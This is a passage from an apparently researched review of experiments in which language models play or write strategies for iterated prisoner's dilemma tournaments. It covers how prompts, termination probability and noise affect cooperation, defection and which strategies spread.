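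ChatGPT-4o is the exception. Self-refinement removed its threshold, and aggressive takeovers from the biased start fell from 66% with the Default prompt to 49%. Willis and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4o with self-refinement carries a significant risk of aggressive outcomes, particularly when most agents start out aggressive. But 49% is well below the baseline and lower than the result with the Default prompt.

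Both authors warn that refinement could make aggression more viable, but it may also make the aggressive strategies less aggressive. The average gap between the cooperation rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and aggressive strategies was 56 percentage points under the Default prompt and 16 after refinement. Aggression takes over more often under Refine, but a population made up entirely of Sonnet's aggressive strategies averages 2.43 points a round under that prompt, compared with 1.00 under Default.

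The index can mislead about which disposition will take over, because averaging across opponents hides the threshold. Under the Prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same index, at 0.822 and 0.825. From the biased start, however, aggression took over in 65% of runs for Gemini and 46% for GPT. Two thirds of the population is aggressive at that start, so matches against aggressive opponents matter most. In those matches, Gemini's aggressive strategies outscored its cooperative ones by 1.29 to 0.99, while GPT's aggressive strategies scored lower than its cooperative ones, at 1.98 to 2.39.

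The effect of the prompt also complicates claims about providers. Zúñiga Bolívar calls provider identity the strongest correlate of the outcome in the May study, but from the biased noiseless start, the averages vary more across the three prompt styles (from 24% under Default to 51% under Refine) than across the four models (from 32% to 53%).

The August study divides the Chinese models into two that resist takeover by aggression, Kimi and Qwen, and two that are prone to it, GLM and DeepSeek. This grouping is based mainly on the Default prompt with a balanced start, where aggression took over in 1% to 9% of runs and four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant. The grouping doesn't hold for every prompt. Under the Prose prompt with a biased start, aggression took over in 57% of Kimi's runs and 48% of DeepSeek's.

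### Other mixes and other strategies

These experiments used only two starting mixes. Starting with 10 aggressive players would test the thresholds more directly, but the predicted effect is small in a population of 12. For GLM-5.1 under the Prose prompt, the formula predicts an 86% chance that aggression takes over from there, compared with a baseline of 83%. The test would be clearer with a population of 120.

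Willis and colleagues' 2026 study of larger groups tried every mixture of a model's Collective and Selfish strategies, though without selection. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Many of these two models' Collective strategies seem to keep contributing only while enough others do. Welfare stayed good for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite even in groups of Selfish strategies, which contributed more often than the other two models' Selfish strategies. These figures measure group welfare, and a type can still spread while making the group worse off.

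The May study suggests how much a result can depend on the set of strategies a model wrote. Its first version used incomplete sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 7 strategies instead of 75 under the Refine prompt. When Zúñiga Bolívar generated full sets, the most common outcome of the balanced runs with that prompt changed from neutral to cooperative.

Comparisons between the three studies are also uncertain because different models wrote the code. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the programs for all four Chinese models. To check whether this choice mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 rewrite about a tenth of the August programs and repeated the balanced runs. The rate of aggressive takeovers changed by no more than 4 percentage points, but the most common outcome switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve cases. He concludes that the differences in aggression don't depend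 on which model writes the code, but the test is weak because rewriting all the programs could have a larger effect.

Each prisoner's dilemma population contained strategies from only one provider, so the results can't show whether aggressive Gemini strategies would take over a population of cooperative Claude ones. The 2026 study of larger groups let models compete, and the outcome depended on the game. Gemini strategies made up 84% of the final population in the common pool game with groups of four, and GPT strategies made up 87% in the collective risk game with groups of 64.

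### Generations that diverge from similar starts

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) provides earlier evidence that small initial differences can matter. In its experiments, 12 agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how a recipient had treated its previous partner. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

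Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose populations became richer on average over the generations, which in this game means that they donated more. GPT-4o's populations became poorer in all five runs, and several of Gemini 1.5 Flash's became richer before cooperation crashed. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

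Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this. Even if the first generation's donations had no effect, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two runs in which cooperation failed were the two with the lowest initial donations.

New agents' strategies may also have been biased in one direction regardless of selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude's populations could therefore have become more cooperative even if the survivors had been picked at random.

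*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this kind of bias in a different task. Populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems, and new agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced bankrupt ones. Agents paid a fine for wrong answers in one market and a fee for each token (a short piece of text) they produced in another. In the control, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and whose prompts to rewrite for the new ones.

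Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. In the control it rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the control's rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias in how the model rewrote prompts. The size of each market's effect depends heavily on the baseline. The first market raised accuracy by 57 percentage points relative to its starting point but by 27 relative to the control, while the second lowered it by 27 points relative to its starting point but by 57 relative to the control.

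## How the chance that the game ends changes play and survival

Selection rules and starting mixes act on the scores players earn in their matches, and those scores depend on match length. The termination probability p affects scores in two ways. It determines how many rounds players have in which to benefit from cooperation or suffer retaliation, which affects even programs that ignore p. A language model whose prompt states p may also play differently because of it.

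### When cooperation can sustain itself

Suppose that the opponent plays Grim Trigger. A player who cooperates in every round can expect a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the opening round gets T, and can then do no better than defect for the rest of the match, because Grim Trigger never cooperates again. That player can expect T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

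With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2, so two Grim Trigger players have no reason to start defecting if p is 0.5 or less.

Tit for Tat is easier to exploit because it returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does. An opponent can alternate, defecting for T and then cooperating for S while Tit for Tat hits back, which brings an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating throughout does at least as well when

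δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

For cooperation between two Tit for Tat players to be stable, neither can gain by switching to always defecting or to alternating between defection and cooperation. This requires the chance p that the game ends after each round to be no higher than 1/3, so the chance that it continues must be at least 2/3.

These are the expected totals against Tit for Tat at the three values of p that Payne and Alloui-Cros used:

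| | p = 0.10 (δ = 0.9) | p = 0.25 (δ = 0.75) | p = 0.75 (δ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | **30** | **12** | 4 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 26.3 | 11.4 | **5.33** |
| Always defect | 14 | 8 | **5.33** |

When the chance that the game ends after each round is 10% or 25%, cooperating is the best reply to both Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger, though its advantage is smaller at 25%. At 75%, defecting in the opening round is better against either strategy.

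*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) credits the general result, that patient players can sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end, to James Friedman (1971) and to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986). The result does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, since a lone cooperator among players who always defect loses points. Some opponents, such as Random and Alternator, never reward cooperation because their moves don't depend on what the other player does. Defecting against them is best whatever p is, so a player who cooperated in every round at p = 0.10 would be making a mistake in a field that includes them.

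### How shorter matches affect a fixed strategy

The classic strategies follow the same rules whatever the chance p that a match ends after each round, but their scores and cooperation rates change with p. Against Always Defect, Tit for Tat cooperates only in the opening round. The average match lasts 1/p rounds, so Tit for Tat cooperates in 10% of its moves at p = 0.10, 25% at p = 0.25 and 75% at p = 0.75. Someone who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that Tit for Tat becomes more trusting as matches get shorter.

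A change in a language model's cooperation rate could arise in the same way. To show that the model responded to p, a researcher has to compare its moves in the same situation under different values of p. The opening move is best for this comparison because there is no match history yet. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, the opening prompts differed between tournaments only in p.

### Results at 10%, 25% and 75%

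Payne and Alloui-Cros ran their advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, at all three values. Each type started with two copies.

| | p = 0.10 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected rounds per match, before the cap of 30** | 10 | 4 | 1.33 |
| **Share of moves that were cooperative** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| **Copies at the end** | | | |
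| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Most numerous classic strategy | Bayesian, 7 | all tied on 2 | Suspicious Tit for Tat, 8 |

The paper gives expected lengths of 9, 3 and 1.3 rounds. The 9 and 3 exclude the opening round, while the 1.3 includes it. The paper also gives a range of ±3 rounds around the 9, but the lengths of single matches vary much more. At p = 0.10, their standard deviation is about 8 rounds, even with the cap.

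The basic models played only with a 10% or 25% chance that the game would end. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated less at 25% (47% of moves, down from 63%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed (80%, down from 81%). Payne and Alloui-Cros's population table shows two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo in every phase, although they write that its population declined at 25% because it was too cooperative.

### Did GPT-4o mini become more cooperative?

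GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose to 96% at p = 0.75, where theory favours defection, but it still retaliated. After being exploited, it cooperated only 15.5% of the time at p = 0.10, 18.5% at p = 0.25 and 16.7% at p = 0.75. After mutual cooperation, it almost always cooperated at all three values of p. These figures, from Payne and Alloui-Cros, contradict their description of its behaviour at p = 0.75 as a collapse into "pure, unconditional cooperation".

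It therefore seems to have kept much the same rule for responding to the previous round. Its cooperation rate could still rise because three quarters of the matches ended after one round, before it could retaliate, as in the example of Tit for Tat against Always Defect.

These five defections were GPT-4o mini's only ones in the tournament, so it cooperated in every opening round. That was a mistake at p = 0.75, where cooperating against Tit for Tat earns an average of 1.33 points less per match than defecting, or a quarter less. The model failed to change its opening move when p changed, which is less strange than cooperating more as the game becomes more likely to end.

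The evidence is also limited. Payne and Alloui-Cros report 194 decisions and a cooperation rate of 95.7% for GPT-4o mini in this tournament, but five defections in 194 decisions would make the rate 97.4%. A total of 116 decisions would match the reported rate, and it is close to the 123 expected from two copies playing 23 matches each in two phases.

They also find GPT-4o mini's play at p = 0.25 puzzling. After exploiting an opponent, it returned to cooperation 56% of the time, up from 33% at p = 0.10. They think a shorter future should have the opposite effect. But against Tit for Tat, returning to cooperation is the right move at both values. At p = 0.25, a player who has just defected can expect 9 more points by accepting one round of punishment and then cooperating, but only 4 by defecting for the rest of the match. Returning to cooperation beats continued defection whenever δ, the chance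 of another round, is above 1/3. It is the wrong move against Grim Trigger, so how sensible it was depends on which opponents GPT-4o mini had exploited.

### Did Gemini respond to the termination probability?

The evidence that p changed Gemini's play is much stronger. At p = 0.75, Gemini never cooperated after the first round, so the 2% of its moves that were cooperative must all have been opening moves. It therefore opened with cooperation roughly 30 times in about 1,080 matches, counting a match between two Gemini players twice. At p = 0.10, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves but seldom returned to cooperation once either player had defected, so it must have opened with cooperation most of the time. The opening prompts differed only in p, so p almost certainly caused the change, unless Google altered the model between the tournaments.

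The smaller drop from 85% to 77% between 10% and 25% is harder to interpret. After mutual cooperation, Gemini went on cooperating 99% of the time at 10% and 98% at 25%. After being exploited, it almost always defected in both tournaments. But Alternator and Random died out in the 10% tournament and kept both copies throughout the 25% one, so Gemini had more reason to defect at 25% even if its rule stayed the same. The published logs contain the opening moves, so anyone could check whether these changed between 10% and 25%, ideally using only the first phase, when the field was the same in both tournaments.

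### Who survived at 75%

The population changed fastest at p = 0.75:

| Phase | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Suspicious Tit for Tat | GPT-4o mini | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

This result is expected in theory, because players who defect in the first round have the advantage when most matches last only one round. It doesn't show that players had to reason about p to survive, because Suspicious Tit for Tat, a fixed program that always defects in the first round, was as numerous as Gemini in the second phase and nearly as numerous in the third. The program opened the same way at p = 0.10, where it fell to a single copy.

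By the fourth phase, only these two types remained. In nearly every round between them, both players defected and earned 1 point each, so the final count of 16 to 8 is not evidence that Gemini played better.

Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that, with a 75% chance of the game ending, Gemini averaged only slightly more points a move than GPT-4o mini (2.207 against 2.171), although Gemini took over most of the population and GPT-4o mini died out. The two averages cover different periods. Gemini's includes the last two phases, when it had no cooperators left to exploit and scored about 1 point a move. GPT-4o mini's covers only the two phases before it disappeared.

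Chance also matters more when matches are short. Two copies of a type make about 60 moves in a phase at p = 0.75, compared with about 440 at p = 0.10, so their average score is much less reliable. Gradual lost both of its copies after the first phase, while Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger kept theirs. All three play identically in the first two rounds, and only one match in 16 goes past the second round. Their different results were therefore mostly luck, perhaps magnified by the adjustment that keeps the population at 24.

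Payne and Alloui-Cros found the population most stable at a 25% chance of ending, less stable at 10% and least stable at 75%. Rounding held the 25% population still, and the payoffs offer another partial explanation. Always defecting against Tit for Tat averages 1.4 points a move at 10%, 2 at 25% and 4 at 75%, while cooperating with it averages 3 at all three. Against Always Defect, defecting beats playing Tit for Tat by 0.1, 0.25 and 0.75 points a move. Defection therefore does clearly worse overall at 10% and clearly better at 75%. At 25% its gains and losses come closer to cancelling out, so selection favours neither strategy as strongly.

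### Do the stated reasons drive the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros randomly sampled about 3,200 of the models' written reasons. Two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, labeled whether each reason mentioned the match's length or its chance of ending, and they agreed in 84% of cases. The table uses only the cases where they agreed, and it combines each company's basic and advanced models for the 10% and 25% chances of ending.

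| | p = 0.10 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons that mention the horizon** | | | |
| Google | 65% of 1,077 | 55% of 218 | 99% of 148 |
| OpenAI | 58% of 652 | 43% of 129 | 30% of 10 |
| **Cooperation rate with and without a mention** | | | |
| Google | 87% and 85% | 63% and 82% | 1% and 0% |
| OpenAI | 93% and 87% | 82% and 78% | 100% and 100% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that OpenAI's models thought less about the horizon as it got shorter, and that this proved disastrous when the chance of the game ending was 75%. In that condition, three of the models' ten reasons mentioned the horizon, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The paper also says that Google's models considered time in 94% of their reasons and OpenAI's in 76%, but combining the counts for the separate conditions, including the tournament that brought back Random, gives 70% and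 58%.

The link between mentioning the horizon and cooperating varied between tournaments. When the chance of ending was 25%, Google's models cooperated less when they mentioned the horizon. In the tournament with Random put back, they cooperated in 93% of the cases where they mentioned it and 14% of those where they didn't, although only 22 reasons didn't mention it.

In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round (p = 0.75), Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds because of that 75% chance, and decided to cooperate in the first. The correct figure is 1.33 rounds. Four would be right if 75% were the chance of continuing, and cooperation would then have been sensible. This was the only time in the labelled sample from that tournament that Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini would probably have defected had it calculated correctly,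 so the written reasoning must help to produce the move.

They give a second example from a tournament with a 25% chance that the game ends. An OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated in all four previous rounds, and then cooperated with Random, although Random had just defected. They argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had chosen its move from the real history and made up a reason afterwards. They also note that a model writes its reason before its move as part of one continuous output, and that the content of the reasons varies systematically with the moves.

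The correlations can't show whether writing down a reason affects the move. The termination probability and the match history are both in the prompt, and either could influence the reason and the move separately. A model that was about to defect because of the 75% termination probability might mention it even if writing it down didn't affect the move.

The two mistakes are better evidence, because in each case the move fits the false statement and not the true one in the prompt. But a model already inclined to cooperate could have produced a false statement that justified cooperating. These are also only two cases from a large dataset, and they don't show how often a model made a similar mistake and then played as usual. In one contrary example, at p = 0.75, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the chance of ending and then cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the match went on.

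An experiment could directly test how far a model's moves follow its written reasons. The researcher would change "4 rounds" to "1.33 rounds" in Gemini's mistaken reason, correct whatever followed from it, and let the model complete its move. The researcher would repeat this many times, and would also insert errors into correct reasons. Asking for moves with no written reason would show whether a model responds to p without one.

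### Telling five models the termination probability

Pal and colleagues repeated the five questions from their baseline experiment, but added a sentence to the prompt giving the termination probability. They asked for moves without an explanation and fixed the situations in advance, so the actual length of a match couldn't affect the answers. Any consistent change in the answers is a response to the stated probability.

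The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 50 trials, for the situations in which the answers changed most:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening round | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after mutual defection | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5, after exploiting the opponent | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
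| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |

Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as p rose, as theory and experiments with people suggest. GPT-4o's answers varied without a clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at every value of p, and Llama 3.3 70B played Grim Trigger, apart from two cooperative choices after mutual defection at p = 0.1.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because a second table, which lists the strategies inferred from the same experiment, has different figures. There, Gemini's opening cooperation falls from 98% to 74%, 50% and 46%, and the rate at p = 0.5 is more than twice the rate in the counts above. GPT-4o's figures also differ. Gemini's cooperation falls in both versions, but the size of the fall isn't clear.

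A model can respond to p in the right direction and still play badly for that p. Pal and colleagues checked whether each inferred strategy was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent could earn more against it than a copy of it would. Gemini's and GPT-5's strategies failed this test at all four values of p. Llama's strategy was Grim Trigger regardless of the termination probability, and it passed at all four values, including p = 0.5, the highest value at which Grim Trigger is an equilibrium in this game.

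Claude's Forgiver failed at every value of p, the chance that the match ends after each round. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver retaliates once and returns to cooperation. That is 6 points every two rounds, the same as for cooperating, but the higher score comes first. Defecting therefore has a higher expected total whenever the match might end between the two rounds. At p = 0.10 the expected totals are 31.1 for defecting and 30 for cooperating, and at p = 0.5 they are 7.3 and 6.

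Claude did distinguish between repeated and one-round games. When Pal and colleagues described a game with no later rounds, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in none of 50 trials, Gemini in 8 and Llama in all 50. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also report in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas. Yet Claude and GPT-4o always opened with cooperation at p = 0.5, when half of all matches would last a single round. Both models seem to have considered whether the game could repeat, but not how many rounds to expect.

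The wording may have encouraged this, since the printed prompt described an interaction "over several rounds" even at p = 0.5.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) interprets results from another repeated game in a similar way. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, cooperated more when the prompt stated a chance of continuing than when it stated a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models, and models without that training, played the same way in both cases. The paper concludes that the larger model recognised which kind of game it was in but didn't reason backwards from the last round.

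Results can also change from one model to its successor. Pal and colleagues cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a chance that the game would end, however small. GPT-4o did not respond to such prompts this way.

### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play each other for exactly ten rounds and told them so. By backward induction, they should defect in every round. Even a player who expects the others to cooperate gains by defecting in round ten. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last one in all of its games, while the other models cooperated to the end.

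That single defection is enough for GPT-5 to win a tournament. GPT-5 scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against each of the other four models, which get 27 against GPT-5 and 30 against one another. Leaving out self-matches, GPT-5 totals 128 points and the others 117 each. When the prompt differs by two words and says "at least 10 rounds", all five models tie. Each pair played only one game under each wording, but the pattern was the same in every game.

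What the players know also affects how a researcher should judge their moves. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a study with the same payoffs, players could exchange messages and cooperated in 89% to 95% of their moves through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this cooperation with the backward-induction prediction, as if the players had known an upper limit on the number of rounds. The revised version withdraws the comparison because nobody had told them the limit, and sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know how long the game will last.

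Leaving the game's length out of the prompt can itself affect play. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played a game of competing producers without knowing how many rounds it would last. They behaved as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term aims, and the pattern of switching depended heavily on the model.

### A tournament with 28 agents

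*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* tested more models than Payne and Alloui-Cros did, using a similar design. Its 28 agents were 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 classic strategies and 3 learning algorithms. They played five-phase tournaments with selection in proportion to score, under different horizons, sampling temperatures and memory conditions. Most of the language models kept cooperating at high rates even at short horizons where theory predicts that everyone will defect. Only GPT-5-mini adapted its play to the horizon in a sophisticated way.

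This supports the finding that many models adjust too little when the game is likely to end soon. It also makes it harder to generalise from Gemini 2.5 Flash's switch to defection at 75%, since none of the Google models in the field adapted as GPT-5-mini did. Different model versions, prompts or horizons could explain the difference.

In some tournaments the agents could keep track of individual opponents, and in others their memory was anonymous. If a player will meet the same opponent again and that opponent remembers it, defecting in a one-round match could lose it points in their next match. Cooperation might then be sensible at a value of p that would rule it out between strangers, so anonymous memory gives a cleaner test of whether a model responds to p.

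### Separating shorter matches from changed play

A tournament that changes the real termination probability and the stated one together can't tell how much each contributed to a model's score. To separate them, a researcher would vary them independently. Let s(a, b) be a model's average score per move when matches end with probability a and the prompt states b. The change in score between 10% and 75% is then:

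[s(0.75, 0.10) − s(0.10, 0.10)] + [s(0.75, 0.75) − s(0.75, 0.10)]

The first bracket is the effect of shorter matches, and the second is the effect of playing differently. The second is always zero for a classic strategy. Suppose a model plays Tit for Tat when told the chance of ending is 10% and always defects when told it is 75%. Against Always Defect, it averages 0.9 points a move at 10%. Shorter matches alone would reduce this to 0.25, and switching to defection raises it to 1. Comparing only the two ordinary tournaments would show the net rise of 0.1 points but not these two larger effects.

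To avoid giving models false information, a researcher could run every match for 30 rounds at each stated probability and weight the payoff in round t by δ^(t − 1), the chance that a real match would have reached that round. The models would not know whether the match had already ended for scoring. One set of matches would then give scores for any real termination probability. This weighting would also reduce the effect of luck in match lengths, which is greatest for the small samples at 75%. The population should stay fixed, since selection also changes the opponents.

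Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a related design, which they took from an experiment with people. Some games continued with a stated probability δ after each round, and others had a known, fixed number of rounds equal to the average length of the random ones. Their payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so Grim Trigger needs a δ of at least 0.54 and Tit for Tat at least 0.64. The people in the original experiment cooperated at these rates:

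| Average number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% (δ = 0) | 10% |
| 2 | 27% (δ = 0.5) | 10% |
| 4 | 38% (δ = 0.75) | 21% |

The average number of rounds is the same across each row, so it can't explain why people cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be last. The 27% is notable because δ = 0.5 is below both thresholds. People also cooperated more than the theory for self-interested players allows, although their cooperation rose with δ.

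Zheng and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek under the same conditions. The models also cooperated more when future interaction was possible, but they applied rules like this more rigidly than people did and were less sensitive to changes in the game.

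## How errors in carrying out moves change the outcome

In the tournaments described so far, players always made the moves they chose. Some tournaments add noise, a fixed chance that a player makes the opposite of the move they chose. Willis and colleagues ran half their conditions with a 10% chance of such an error for each player in each round. At that rate, at least one of the two moves is unintended in 19% of rounds, and each player makes about 100 unintended moves in a 1,000-round match.

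Noise affects every match, including those between two players that would otherwise cooperate, whereas a Random player affects only its own matches. Noise changes a move after it is chosen, while sampling temperature affects what a language model chooses. A defection that results from sampling variation is therefore still the model's choice. When models write strategies in advance, temperature matters only during the writing, but noise can change a move in any round.

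### How one error spreads

Suppose that two Tit for Tat players, A and B, are cooperating when an error turns one of A's moves into a defection. Each then copies the other's last move:

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defect (error) | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Defect (error) | Defect | 1, 1 |
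| 6 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

After the error in round 2, the players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. They would continue like this indefinitely without another error. In round 5, A means to cooperate but defects by mistake, and from then on both players defect until the next error. If the error in round 5 had changed B's move instead, both would have cooperated until the next error.

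The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for any error rate between 0 and 1/2, the players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes over a long match. Each therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose at random.

The error rate determines how quickly the average falls. If e is the chance of an error, the expected score in round t is:

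2.25 + (1 − 2e)^t − (1 − 2e)^(2t)/4

At 10% noise, two Tit for Tat players average 2.89 points each in the first round, 2.35 in the tenth and 2.26 in the twentieth. At 1% noise, they average 2.94 points a round over a ten-round match, but only 2.29 over a 1,000-round match. Noise that hardly matters in a short match can therefore ruin their cooperation in a long one.

Two Always Cooperate players score much higher than two Tit for Tat players at 10% noise. Both cooperate in 81% of rounds, exactly one defects in 18%, and both defect in 1%. Each averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 points a round. The errors themselves therefore lower the average by only 0.11 points from the 3 points of mutual cooperation, and retaliation accounts for the other 0.64 points that Tit for Tat loses.

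### Generosity, contrition and Win-Stay Lose-Shift

Always Cooperate avoids feuds, but anyone can exploit it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways to recover from errors without being so easy to exploit.

A generous player sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. Two generous players score more with each other the more they forgive, but if they forgive too much, opponents can gain by defecting against them. Suppose errors are rare and a player forgives a defection with probability g. An opponent who defects once gains T − R in that round. If the opponent then cooperates, the player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the opponent gets S instead of R. The opponent therefore gains nothing overall if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R. An opponent who always defects averages gT + (1 − g)P, which must be no more than R.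 The best g is the highest that meets both conditions. This is Molander's limit from earlier, which is 1/3 for the usual payoffs. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of research on the game, also gives 1/3.

A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. If a contrite player A defects by accident, its opponent B retaliates in the next round, but A keeps cooperating because its own mistake caused the retaliation. Both then cooperate again. A contrite player still retaliates when its opponent defects first. It has to know which of its own defections were errors, and a program can work this out by comparing the move it chose with the move in the match history.

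Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players recover from an error through a round of mutual defection. If A defects by accident, A scores 5 and repeats its move, while B scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and switch back to cooperation.

The following scores, in points a round, are for 1,000-round matches with 10% noise:

| Strategy | Against its own copy | Always Defect's score against it |
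|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2.89 | 4.41 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 2.81 | 1.64 |
| Generous Tit for Tat (g = 1/3) | 2.74 | 2.54 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| Grim Trigger | 1.30 | 1.29 |

Two copies of any strategy in the table would average 3 points without noise. Grim Trigger loses the most because a single error, which usually comes within the first few rounds, makes both players defect for the rest of the match.

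Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates well with itself but does badly against Always Defect, because it returns to cooperation every time both players defect. A lone Always Defect player in a population of Win-Stay Lose-Shift players would average 2.85 points a round, while the others would average 2.60.

This fits Wu and Axelrod's finding that Win-Stay Lose-Shift "is not robust". Using tournaments, ecological simulations and theory, they found that the best way to handle noise depends on the other players. Generous Tit for Tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, Contrite Tit for Tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation.

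Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had earlier viewed Win-Stay Lose-Shift more favourably. In 1992 they simulated strategies that responded only to the opponent's last move, and never with complete certainty. Brembs describes how defectors first spread by exploiting forgiving strategies, then declined once few of these remained. If the starting population included a strategy close to Tit for Tat, that strategy replaced the defectors and then gave way to a more generous version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most populations without such a strategy ended up defecting.

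*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) let strategies respond to the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, and introduced new random strategies from time to time. According to Brembs, more than 80% of the 40 simulations ended with a strategy close to Win-Stay Lose-Shift. He also notes that a slight change to the strategy makes it stable against Always Defect. The winner therefore depends on which strategies a simulation allows, as well as on the noise.

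Besides forgiving defections, a program can do well under noise by judging its opponent over many rounds. In a tournament that the Stanford entry credits to Donninger, each move had a 10% chance of being altered, and Tit for Tat came sixth out of 21. Tit for Two Tats finished above it, as did two versions of Downing's program, which had done poorly in Axelrod's tournaments. Downing's program judges an opponent over many rounds, so a single accidental defection has less influence on it.

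Forgiveness also stops helping if there is too much noise. As the chance of an error approaches 50%, a player's moves carry almost no information about its strategy, and always defecting becomes the best reply.

### Scores of strategies that models wrote

The next table shows how 10% noise changed the scores, in points per round, that Willis and colleagues measured. The last column shows how much less an aggressive strategy scored than a cooperative one against a cooperative opponent.

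| Model and prompt | Cooperative against cooperative | Aggression's shortfall against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 3.00 → 2.62 | 0.91 → 0.45 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 → 2.61 | 0.42 → 0.14 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 → 2.74 | 0.53 → 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.57 → 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 → 2.05 | 0.68 → 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 → 2.51 | 0.40 → 0.09 |

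ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies recovered from errors fairly well. Under the Default prompt they averaged 2.62 points, about what two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.07, less than two Tit for Tat players score. Willis and colleagues estimate that about half of the rounds between Claude's strategies ended in mutual defection.

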